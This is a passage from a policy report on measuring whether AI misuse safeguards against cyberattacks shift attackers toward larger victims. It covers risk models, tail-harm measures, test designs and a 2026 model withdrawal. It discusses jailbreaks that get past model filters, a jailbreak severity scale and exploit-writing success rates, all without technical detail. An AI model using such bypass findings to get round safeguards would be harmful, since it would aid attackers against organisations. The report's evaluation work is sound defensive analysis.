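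With three classes of attacker and three of target, the developer has to estimate nine values or curves for each of the four quantities in the formula, plus 27 movement shares. Many of these would be guesses. A simpler version with two classes of target would still avoid the error in the example. The developer could also report a range of results for different guesses about movement.

### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

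The nonprofit SaferAI has built something close to a class-by-class calculation, but for the effects of AI rather than safeguards. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two pairs of scenarios, one on ransomware attacks against companies and one on sabotage of infrastructure facilities, differ only in whether the victim is small or large.

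Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues estimate the chance of success by splitting an attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and multiplying the chances of completing each step, given that the previous one succeeded.

They then asked experts how AI would change these numbers. The experts saw hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two standard tests, and estimated each factor for a world where attackers had an AI model that could complete a given task. Each expert gave a best guess and a plausible range, then revised them after a group discussion. A simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of annual harm.

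This process takes a lot of expert time. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. Only nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part, and they covered one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The most relevant results concern target uplift, the paper's term for the extent to which AI lets attackers move from smaller victims to larger, richer and often better-defended ones. Target uplift has no formula, so Murray and colleagues compare the two sizes of victim in each pair.

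| Scenario | Number of attackers as AI improves | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, small companies | Rises | Large increase |
| Ransomware, large companies | Hardly changes | Modest increase |
| Sabotage, small facilities | Falls behind the number attacking large facilities | Larger increase |
| Sabotage, large facilities | Rises relative to small facilities | Smaller increase |

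The ransomware models show no clear sign of target uplift. In the infrastructure models, more attackers go after large facilities, but successful attacks on them increase less than those on small ones.

If these patterns are right, taking AI away from ransomware gangs would mainly protect small companies, as the choice rule predicts. Taking it away from saboteurs would mean fewer people try to attack large facilities, although many of those who stopped trying would have failed anyway. But removing AI may not fully undo the effects of adding it, since attackers keep the skills, tools and stolen access they gained with its help.

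The ransomware result deserves little weight. No panel of human experts estimated the large-company scenario. For small companies, human experts expected a much greater rise in risk than simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as great. In the large-company model, total risk even fell when attackers used the AI of the time. Murray and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower than the original estimates and so left out some of the most extreme outcomes.

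The models also can't distinguish new attackers from those who have switched from small targets to large ones, because they estimate the number of attackers independently for each scenario. If the estimates for small and large facilities both rise, the additional attackers on large facilities might previously have attacked small ones or might never have attacked anything before.

### How far AI has moved since October 2025

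Murray and colleagues set their "state of the art" level in October 2025, when the best model they considered solved 55 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and another solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in BountyBench. Zhang and colleagues (2025) built BountyBench from 40 real software flaws that had earned their finders rewards of $10 to $30,485.

Six months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task Anthropic gave it, according to its *System Card* (2026). Once models solve every task in a test, the test can no longer show improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a shift to harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, because models had nearly mastered the earlier ones. No comparable 2026 score for BountyBench seems to be public.

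Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives an idea of what current models can do. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome, it succeeded in 222 of 410 runs.

SaferAI's models include a second, hypothetical level at which AI can complete even the hardest tasks in both tests. AI has now reached that level on Cybench. This makes the infrastructure result more relevant, because most of the relative increase in attackers targeting large facilities came between the October 2025 level and the hypothetical one.

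### Access for some attackers and not others

The models assume that attackers have full access to whatever the AI can do, whether through a jailbreak or an open-weight model, so the models do not measure the effect of safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor, the probability that an attacker gets access.

Using a single probability of access for all attackers would bring back the averaging error. If safeguards kept out half of all attackers, the fifth factor would halve the estimated harm in every scenario, even though the half who still got in might include nearly all the ransomware gangs and state hackers. The probability needs to vary by class of attacker, and also by class of target if the developer screens some requests more strictly.

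Murray and colleagues also leave out how defenders respond to better AI. They warn that experts struggle to estimate rare, extreme losses by intuition, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. Estimating that probability requires treating tail harm separately, as the next section discusses.

### What developers report about severity

Anthropic's recent documents distinguish between types of attacker more clearly for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks. The system card for Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached only the first.

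Earlier system cards show why a threat model limited to novices may not be enough. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." It judged that the less capable Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop biological or chemical weapons, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.

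The first of the two cyberattack tiers covers models that help people carry out attacks with known methods, and the second covers models that run whole operations by themselves and develop new methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the first tier, though closer to the second than earlier models were. Neither definition depends on who the attacker is or how much the victim has to lose.

The safeguards themselves take severity into account. Anthropic says it designed Fable 5's filters to block all help with ransomware and with sabotaging power or water systems. The filters are also meant to block security tests of industrial control systems, which are legitimate work for some users. But the published test of Fable 5.1's filters gives the share of harmful examples caught across all categories, so each example counts equally. Because the filters caught every example in that test, weighting the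 examples by severity would not have changed the result.

How a test weights its tasks matters once some attempts get past the filters. Suppose a test has 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and testers get past the filters on 9 percent of all tasks. They could have succeeded on 10 percent of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, or on 90 percent of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. The second result would be far more worrying if attackers need to complete the hard tasks to get into well-defended companies.

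Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, from 0 for informational findings to 4 for critical ones. It adds up scores for four properties:

- How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including whether it helps experts or only novices.
- How many kinds of attack it works for.
- How easily someone who knows it can turn it into a working attack.
- How easily attackers can find it.

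The first property accounts for route substitution, because a jailbreak scores zero if other available tools can do the same job. The scale has no separate property for the value of the victim. The other three properties give higher scores to jailbreaks that many people could use many times. A jailbreak that took specialists months to find and works for only one kind of attack would score low on two of them, although a state agency planning to sabotage one power company might need nothing more. Anthropic can raise a score when the formula underestimates the danger, including in a case like this.

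Broader risk reports are even less precise. Anthropic's August 2026 report rates each of four threats in words such as "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Such a rating can stay the same while attackers move from one group of victims to another. None of these measures would reveal that shift, though other developers may report differently.

### Whether caution closes the gap

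A defender of these evaluations could reply that they overstate risk on purpose. In the method of Clymer and colleagues, the testers are more skilled than the novices they represent, can start with the easiest requests and can submit answers repeatedly without penalty. Perhaps the overstatement is large enough to cover some shift towards larger victims.

Overstating the attackers' success doesn't reliably provide a large enough safety margin. If the developer in the averaging example assumed twice as many successes as it expected, its estimate would rise from $27.25 million to $54.5 million. That is slightly more than the true figure of $52 million if no attackers move, but well short of the $77 million if five do.

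Being cautious about damage works better. If the developer assumed that every success cost $100 million, its estimate for the same safeguard would be $250 million. True harm would exceed that only if at least 40 of the 50 blocked attackers moved to larger targets, far more than the crime studies give reason to expect. A developer that could justify the release even at $250 million wouldn't need data on retargeting, but it would need to know the largest plausible loss, and cyber incidents have no obvious upper limit.

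The same caution is misleading when choosing between safeguards. If each successful attack is assumed to cause $100 million in harm, the estimated total is $500 million without a safeguard, $250 million with one that stops 50 attacks on smaller targets, and $475 million with one that stops five attacks on larger targets. The first safeguard seems to prevent ten times as much harm as the second, but it actually prevents a tenth as much. Overstating the harm both with and without a safeguard doesn't produce a cautious estimate of how much harm the safeguard prevents.

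Cautious assumptions about novices also don't account for other attackers. Testers with a novice's budget can't show what a gang with millions of dollars could achieve, and they can't legally bribe an employee or buy a stolen identity. The developer can ask experts to allow for illegal methods, as Clymer and colleagues suggest for bans, but those experts would need to consider wealthier attackers too. The calculation also omits anyone who abandons the pathway under study for a more harmful one, however cautious its other assumptions are.

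Clymer and colleagues warn that excessive caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies unnecessarily. If the threshold were $100 million, the $250 million estimate would require the developer to restrict the assistant. Estimating harm separately for each class of target would let the developer be cautious where mistakes cost most. The developer could assume that the safeguard stops no attacks on larger targets and that one in ten blocked attackers switches to them. The estimate would then be $77 million, which is below the threshold and still accounts for retargeting.

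## How to measure a change in the worst harms and attribute it to a safeguard

The $77 million estimate rests on guesses about where blocked attackers go. To check them, the developer has to find out what happens to severe incidents after the safeguard takes effect. This requires a measure that doesn't rise merely because minor attacks disappear, and a comparison that shows what would have happened without the safeguard. Even then, severe incidents may be too rare to give a clear answer.

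### Four measures of tail harm

Evaluators can describe tail harm in at least four ways:

- The exceedance rate is the expected number of incidents per year whose harm is above a stated threshold.
- Total tail harm is the harm from all those incidents added together.
- The tail's share is total tail harm divided by the harm from all incidents, large and small.
- Expected shortfall is the average harm in the worst q percent of incidents, such as the worst 5 percent.

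Suppose there are 100 attacks in a year. Ninety cause $200,000 of harm each, six cause $2 million each, and the other four cause $12 million, $15 million, $20 million and $23 million. The threshold for a severe attack is $10 million. The table compares that year with two possible years after a safeguard. In one, 60 of the small attacks disappear. In the other, 61 disappear, but one of the blocked attackers causes a $20 million incident instead.

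| Measure | Before | 60 small attacks disappear | 61 disappear, one attacker moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Total harm | $100m | $88m | $107.8m |
| Exceedance rate | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total tail harm | $70m | $70m | $90m |
| Tail's share | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $14.4m | $21.5m | $21.5m |

Removing 60 small attacks leaves the four severe attacks unchanged but raises both the tail's share and the expected shortfall. The shortfall rises because the worst 5 percent of 100 attacks is five attacks, one of which cost only $2 million, while the worst 5 percent of 40 attacks is the two largest. The shortfall also does not reflect the extra severe attack in the last column. Evaluators should therefore report the exceedance rate and total tail harm first. They can correct the shortfall by averaging a fixed number of incidents, such as the five worst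 of each year, which gives $14.4 million, $14.4 million and $18 million for the three cases.

Published figures often use the less reliable measures. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, reports that the worst 10 percent of cyber loss events cost more than $28 million each on average in 2024, almost five times as much as in 2008. This average is an expected shortfall, so it doesn't reflect how many such events there were. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2026) finds that publicly known security incidents increased by 650 percent over 15 years. If the number of events with known losses grew as fast, the worst tenth now contains 7.5 times as many events, and their total harm grew more than thirtyfold.

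An evaluator who keeps the threshold at $10 million for years will count more and more incidents simply because prices rise. Several thresholds, such as $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, are also safer than one, because the exceedance rate for a single threshold gives an $11 million incident the same weight as a $6 billion one. For hospitals, hours of lost emergency care may be a better unit than dollars.

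### Why average losses don't settle

In many kinds of data on losses, the chance that a large incident's harm X exceeds some value x is roughly

P(X > x) = (u / x)^α

Here u is the size above which the formula holds, and α is the tail exponent. If α is 2, an incident ten times larger is 100 times rarer. If α is 1, it is only ten times rarer, so each tenfold size range adds as much expected harm as the one below it. If α is 1 or less, expected harm keeps growing without limit as larger sizes are included, so the theoretical average is infinite.

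The multi-victim events that Henderson and colleagues studied have an exponent of about 0.74. At that value, collecting ten times as many incidents typically makes the largest one about 22 times as large, and the average more than doubles instead of settling. With an exponent of 1.24, the average does settle eventually, but halving its typical error takes about 36 times as many incidents, compared with four times for data such as people's heights.

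Most estimates for cyber incidents are near or below 1. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,792 losses from 2008 to 2020 and concluded that cyber losses are mostly "of the infinite mean type", whatever the industry or kind of incident. Malicious data breaches, for example, had a median loss of $530,000 and a mean of about $25 million. However, fewer than 3 percent of the incidents in the study's source had enough information to use, and those with a known cost may be unusual.

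*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the exponent for breaches caused by hacking fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. It measured a breach's size by the number of personal records exposed, which isn't the same as harm.

*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used 60,985 losses that victims reported to the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces. The preferred method gave an exponent of 1.24, with a narrow margin of error, but two standard methods gave about 1.0 on the same data. Even with tens of thousands of losses, the conclusion about whether the average is finite can depend on the method. Most of these complaints were about fraud, and the median loss was only €522, so the exponent for attacks on large organisations could differ.

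The true average can't be infinite, because there is only a finite amount to lose. The breach study found that a curve with an upper limit fitted its largest cases well, and Henderson and colleagues couldn't rule out curves that fall off faster at the largest values. But a limit far above anything yet observed does little to stabilize an average taken over two or three years.

The exponent matters most for the question decision-makers often ask, which is how likely harm is to exceed a given amount. If incidents above a threshold u occur independently at a rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one above x in a year is

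1 − exp(−λ × (u / x)^α)

If there are ten incidents a year above $10 million, the annual chance of an incident above $1 billion is 28 percent with an exponent of 0.74 and 3 percent with an exponent of 1.24. Henderson and colleagues expect an event ten times the size of the MOVEit campaign about every 28 years, but their projections are just as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 40 years.

The exceedance rate is the most stable of the four measures for judging a safeguard, because one enormous incident adds only one to the count. The same incident can make up most of the total tail harm, as the Binance theft made up nearly three quarters of the cryptocurrency losses counted by early November 2026. Evaluators can report the total with and without the largest incident, or cap the harm counted from each incident.

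Average severity is even less stable. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) reports that the severity of the insurer's cyber claims fell by more than half in the first half of 2025, while the number of claims stayed at around 300. Allianz credits better security at large companies. But claim sizes are heavy-tailed, so with only about 300 claims, one or two very large losses a year earlier could produce the same fall.

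Insurance data can also understate large losses because policies have limits. An insurer that covers losses up to $50 million may record a $500 million loss as $50 million. This lowers estimates of total tail harm but doesn't affect an exceedance rate if the threshold is below the policy limits.

### Weighting incidents by severity

Criminologists sometimes combine crimes of different severity into one number. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index weights each offence by the starting-point prison sentence, in days, in English sentencing guidelines, so a robbery counts far more than a shoplifting offence. An index like this avoids much of the problem of heavy tails because it weights each incident by the typical harm of its class instead of its actual harm.

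The index would not detect retargeting if it were copied directly. If the weight depends only on the offence, a ransomware attack on a dental practice counts as much as one on a hospital chain. The weights for AI misuse would also have to depend on the victim, for example on how many people rely on its services.

Even with good weights, a fall in minor attacks can hide a rise in severe ones. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a weight of 1 and an attack on a large hospital a weight of 50. If 60 attacks on small firms disappear and one more hospital is hit, the index falls by 10. People may reasonably accept that trade, but evaluators should also publish the count for each class so that people know they are making it.

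### Letting test teams choose their victims

Developers can look for retargeting before they release a safeguard. In the tests behind the AI Security Institute's uplift model, testers try to get a fixed set of requests answered. A test for retargeting would have to let testers choose what to attack and what to attack it with.

A developer could build a closed test network with several imitation victims, such as a shop, a mid-sized company and a hospital chain whose staff watch for intruders. The developer would pay a prize for each successful attack, proportional to the victim's value. Some teams would be students and others professional security testers, with budgets ranging from a few hundred dollars to many thousands. All teams would have the same deadline, but they could keep any unspent money if they stopped early, so giving up would be a real option.

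Within each level of skill and budget, the developer would randomly assign teams to the model with the safeguard or the model without it. Every team could also use other companies' models, open-weight models or no AI. The main result would be the number of successful attacks on the hospital chain per team, because the number per attack would rise whenever weaker teams gave up. The developer would also use the test to estimate the share of attackers who move from one class of victim to another, which is necessary for the class-by-class calculation and can't be obtained from threat reports.

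Rare switching would still be hard to rule out. If none of 300 blocked participants moves to a richer victim, the true share could still be as high as 1 percent. In the hypothetical market described earlier, one deterred attacker in 1,000 switching was enough to cancel the safeguard's benefit. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 3,000 blocked participants. Participants also don't face prison or stand to gain million-dollar ransoms, so real criminals may weigh the same choice differently.

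### Experiments on choosing targets

Laboratory research suggests that people respond to the terms of a crime as the choice rule predicts. Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2011), in *Theft and Deterrence*, gave 116 high school and college students between $8 and $16 each and let them steal real money from one another. Each student saw 13 menus of possible thefts, with different amounts to steal, chances of getting caught and fines. Students could always decline, but nearly half stole something every time.

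An extra dollar available to steal raised the chance of theft by 3 percentage points. An extra dollar on the fine lowered it by 5 points, and each additional percentage point in the chance of getting caught lowered it by 0.3 points. Researchers could use the same design to test the Alchian–Allen prediction by adding the same fee to every theft on the menu and checking whether the students who still stole took larger sums.

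Other experiments come closer to cyberattacks. *Behavioral Determinants of Target Shifting and Deterrence in an Analog Cyber‐Attack Game* (Kusumastuti, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) had participants choose among several targets, each captured in three stages. It studied whether defenders could deter attackers by hiding some of the odds rather than by raising the cost. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) uses data from earlier experiments in which people attacked one of eight or 24 targets with different rewards and penalties. Each game recorded only 30 to 45 attacks, too few to reveal a choice that one person in 100 makes.

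*Assessing the Influence of Different Types of Probing on Adversarial Decision-Making* (2023) varied a cost. It used a computer model of human learning to simulate attackers who could probe a network before attacking a real server or a decoy.

| Cost of probing | Attack the real server | Attack the decoy | Don't attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 40% | 20% |
| Constant | 38% | 39% | 22% |
| Rising | 36% | 38% | 26% |

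The higher costs made a few more attackers quit and hardly changed what the rest attacked. But these attackers were simulated, and they weren't choosing between poor and rich victims. None of the four studies seems to have run the experiment most relevant to AI safeguards, which would add the same cost to every attack and let people choose between victims of very different value.

### Comparisons after release

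A before-and-after comparison mixes a safeguard's effect with everything else that changed, including better models. Developers can avoid some of this with a staggered rollout, introducing the safeguard to different groups at different times in random order. The groups still waiting show what would have happened without it. A police raid or a new model could still coincide with one start date, but probably not with all of them.

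The comparison overstates the safeguard's effect if blocked attackers move into the groups that are still waiting for it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a project to stop purse thefts from women over 60 in a shopping centre, which uses thefts from women aged 45 to 59 as its comparison. In the example, each group suffers 100 thefts before the project. Afterwards, thefts from the older women fall by 40 to 60, but half of those 40 thefts move to the younger women, who now suffer 120. The evaluator sees a fall of 40 in one group and a rise of 20 in the other, and credits the project with preventing 60 thefts when it prevented 20.

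Rolling out an AI safeguard by account would probably fail, because someone whose account is in the first group can open a new one in the second group within minutes. A rollout by type of victim may work better. A developer could apply stricter screening first to requests about hospital systems, then to those about water utilities, and then to those about banks. Incident reports usually identify the victim's industry, so evaluators could count severe incidents in each industry without knowing which model the attacker used. They would still need the total across all industries, in case attackers had moved from hospitals to banks. The weighted displacement quotient handles the same problem by adding an area that displaced crime can't reach, but such an area may not exist for online crime.

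Evaluators also have to decide what to divide by. Many studies estimate the average effect of a measure, which says little about the tail. A tail-focused treatment effect is the change in the probability that a potential victim suffers more than a given amount of harm in a year:

Effect(x) = P(harm > x, with the safeguard) − P(harm > x, without it)

The probability must be calculated over all potential victims, including those not attacked. Suppose the 100 attacks in the first example hit 100 of the 10,000 firms in an industry. The chance that a firm suffers more than $10 million of harm is 0.04 percent both before and after the 60 small attacks disappear, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. If the evaluator looked only at attacked firms, the chance would rise from 4 to 10 percent, and the safeguard would appear to have made severe harm more likely.

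Cyentia tracks risk per firm in roughly this way. It finds that the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled since 2008 for firms with less than $1 billion in revenue, and halved for those with more than $100 billion. This is evidence against a general shift towards the largest victims. However, Cyentia counts incidents of every severity, and the largest firms still average far more incidents each.

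Developers should publish their thresholds, comparison groups and main measure before the rollout. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

### How many severe incidents a test needs

Suppose severe incidents really do increase by half after a safeguard. An evaluator counts A incidents before it and B after it, over equal periods. If incidents occur independently, the uncertainty in the logarithm of B/A is about

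√(1/A + 1/B)

For an evaluator to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in severe incidents at the 5 percent significance level, the natural logarithm of the true ratio of incidents after the safeguard to before must be at least 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. For a 50 percent increase, that logarithm is 0.405. With 80 incidents before and 120 after, the standard error is 0.144, and 2.8 times that is 0.404, so these counts are just enough. If there were ten severe incidents a year before the safeguard, the evaluator would need eight years of data from before it and eight from after.

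| True change in severe incidents | Needed before | Needed after | Years on each side, starting from ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 20% | 430 | 520 | 43 |
| Rise of 50% | 80 | 120 | 8 |
| Doubling | 25 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Fall of 50% | 50 | 25 | 5 |

These periods are optimistic because severe incidents come in clusters. One gang or one software flaw can hit many organisations in the same month. If clustering makes the variance of the yearly counts twice their mean, instead of equal to it as with independent incidents, the evaluator needs twice as many incidents and 16 years of data on each side. A long record from before the safeguard can help. If evaluators knew the old rate exactly, they would need only about three years of data afterwards to detect a 50% rise. But AI models have improved so quickly that the rate from five years ago is a poor guide to what would happen today without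 the safeguard.

A lower threshold gives results sooner. With an exponent of 0.74, ten incidents a year above $10 million imply about 55 above $1 million, enough to detect a 50 percent rise with about a year and a half of data both before and after the safeguard. In the French police data, about 200 losses per quarter exceeded €10,000, so a test at that level would take only weeks. But the concern about retargeting is that a safeguard may affect small and large incidents differently, so a result at €10,000 can't show what happens at $10 million.

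### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026, the US government created a natural experiment. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

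The withdrawal is more useful for measuring effects on harm than most changes of access because its timing didn't depend on a rise in attacks. The government acted because Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The withdrawal also removed the models from all users at once, which no filter or ban does.

However, 19 days is far too short to observe a change in severe incidents. At ten a year, we would expect about 0.5 incidents in that time, or 0.8 if the withdrawal raised the rate by 50 percent. The chance of seeing no severe incidents would be 59 percent without the rise and 46 percent with it. The period before the withdrawal is only three days, in which we would expect less than 0.1 incidents.

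Other problems would remain even with more incidents. Few attackers can have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days, and Mythos 5 was available only to a few trusted partners. Those partners used it for defence, so a rise in successful attacks could have come from weaker defences instead of displaced attackers. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Intrusions that began in June might not have become public until months later.

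Attackers could also use other models. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. These were routine tasks, so the result doesn't mean that weaker models could replace Fable 5 in a difficult attack.

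The models' return is no better as a test, because Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. A change in July could therefore reflect the model's return, the new filter or both.

The withdrawal is more informative about events that happen every day. Anthropic kept running Opus 4.8 and its other models, so it could check whether accounts that had tried to misuse Fable 5 made the same requests to those models after 12 June, and whether they named the same victims. Hundreds of such requests would be enough to measure route substitution within Anthropic's products. Tracking people who moved to GPT-5.5 or Kimi would require data from other developers.

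### What evaluators can measure sooner

Severe incidents are so rare that evaluators need earlier signs, such as near misses. An evaluator could define a near miss as an attack that does no major damage but reaches, or is a serious attempt to reach, a system whose failure would cause severe harm. The failed attempt on the Monterrey water utility would count. If there are 20 near misses for every severe incident, ten severe incidents a year imply 200 near misses, and the evaluator could detect a 50% rise in near misses with about five months of data from before the safeguard and five months from after.

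This works only if near misses and severe incidents rise and fall together. A safeguard that forces attackers onto a weaker model may turn some severe incidents into near misses, so near misses could increase because the safeguard is working. Evaluators should therefore record how far each attack got, because a rise in attacks that fail at the first layer of defence means something different from a rise in attacks that stop one step short of a blackout.

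Near misses may be the only data on attacks that have never succeeded. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If there were no such attacks before AI, a forecaster cannot estimate a percentage increase and has to guess the new number directly.

Developers can also count attempts by type of victim. When an automated system flags a request, a reviewer or another model can record whether the apparent victim is a person, a small firm, a large company or an essential service. A developer that flags 50 attempts a week against hospitals and utilities could detect a 50% increase by comparing about two weeks of data from before a safeguard is introduced with about two weeks from after. Many attackers don't name their victims, but a list of servers or a stolen document may still identify them.

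A new safeguard often comes with better detection, which makes attempts appear to increase. To avoid this, the developer can keep the old detection system running and compare only what that system flags before and after the safeguard is introduced. The developer should also review a random sample of unflagged conversations, since attackers may have learned to avoid the words that trigger a flag.

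The best evidence would link attempts to misuse AI models to what happened to the victims. Developers have records of the attempts, insurers know what successful attacks cost, and the police may know who carried them out. A trusted organisation could match these records by comparing malware, payment wallets and dates, without publishing the names of victims or users. It could then check whether attackers banned by one developer later attacked larger victims, including with another company's model.

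Parts of such a system exist. NetDiligence pools claims from many insurers, covering organisations with annual revenue from under $12,000 to over $230 billion. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publication. But warnings about misuse don't include victims' losses, and insurance claims rarely show which tools the attacker used.

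AI could do some of the matching. Henderson and colleagues used Google's Gemini to group insurance claims by event, based on their descriptions. When they checked 300 claims it had linked to larger events and 300 it had classified as isolated, they found four mistakes. A model could be used to sort claims by type of victim in the same way, but this wouldn't reveal whether an attacker used AI if the investigators never found out.

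Pooling makes the largest incidents easier to study, but they are still rare. The NetDiligence data described at the start of the report contain eight claims above $100 million in five years. At that rate, collecting 80 would take 50 years. For harms of that size, evaluators will have to rely on attempts, near misses and tests with human teams, and use the incidents themselves mainly to check that nothing has gone badly wrong.

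### Reading the results

The table lists combinations that evaluators might find after a safeguard takes effect. Several match the five outcomes set out at the start.

| Result | What it probably means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks fall, but the exceedance rate stays flat | The safeguard stops mainly minor attacks | There may be too few severe incidents to reveal a rise or fall |
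| The tail's share and expected shortfall rise, but the exceedance rate stays flat | A composition effect | A small increase in severe incidents would look the same |
| Attacks fall and the exceedance rate rises | Retargeting | Better models, new attackers or one large campaign could cause the rise |
| Known attackers move to larger victims after a ban | Retargeting by those attackers | Evaluators can follow only the attackers they recognise |
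| Misuse of the developer's model falls, but severe incidents by other routes rise | Route substitution | Attackers who never used the developer's model may account for the rise |
| Severe incidents fall in the protected industry and rise in the comparison industry | Displacement between industries | Subtracting one change from the other overstates the benefit |
| Severe incidents fall in both industries | Diffusion of benefits | Police raids or better defences could have the same effect |
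| Attempts on valuable victims rise, but severe incidents don't | Attackers are aiming higher and failing | Detection may have improved, or the harm may not have appeared yet |
| Near misses rise and severe incidents fall | Attackers have weaker tools, or victims have better defences | Victims may have started reporting more failed attacks |
| Average harm falls sharply in one year | The worst incidents have become less severe | One very large loss in the previous year could explain the fall |
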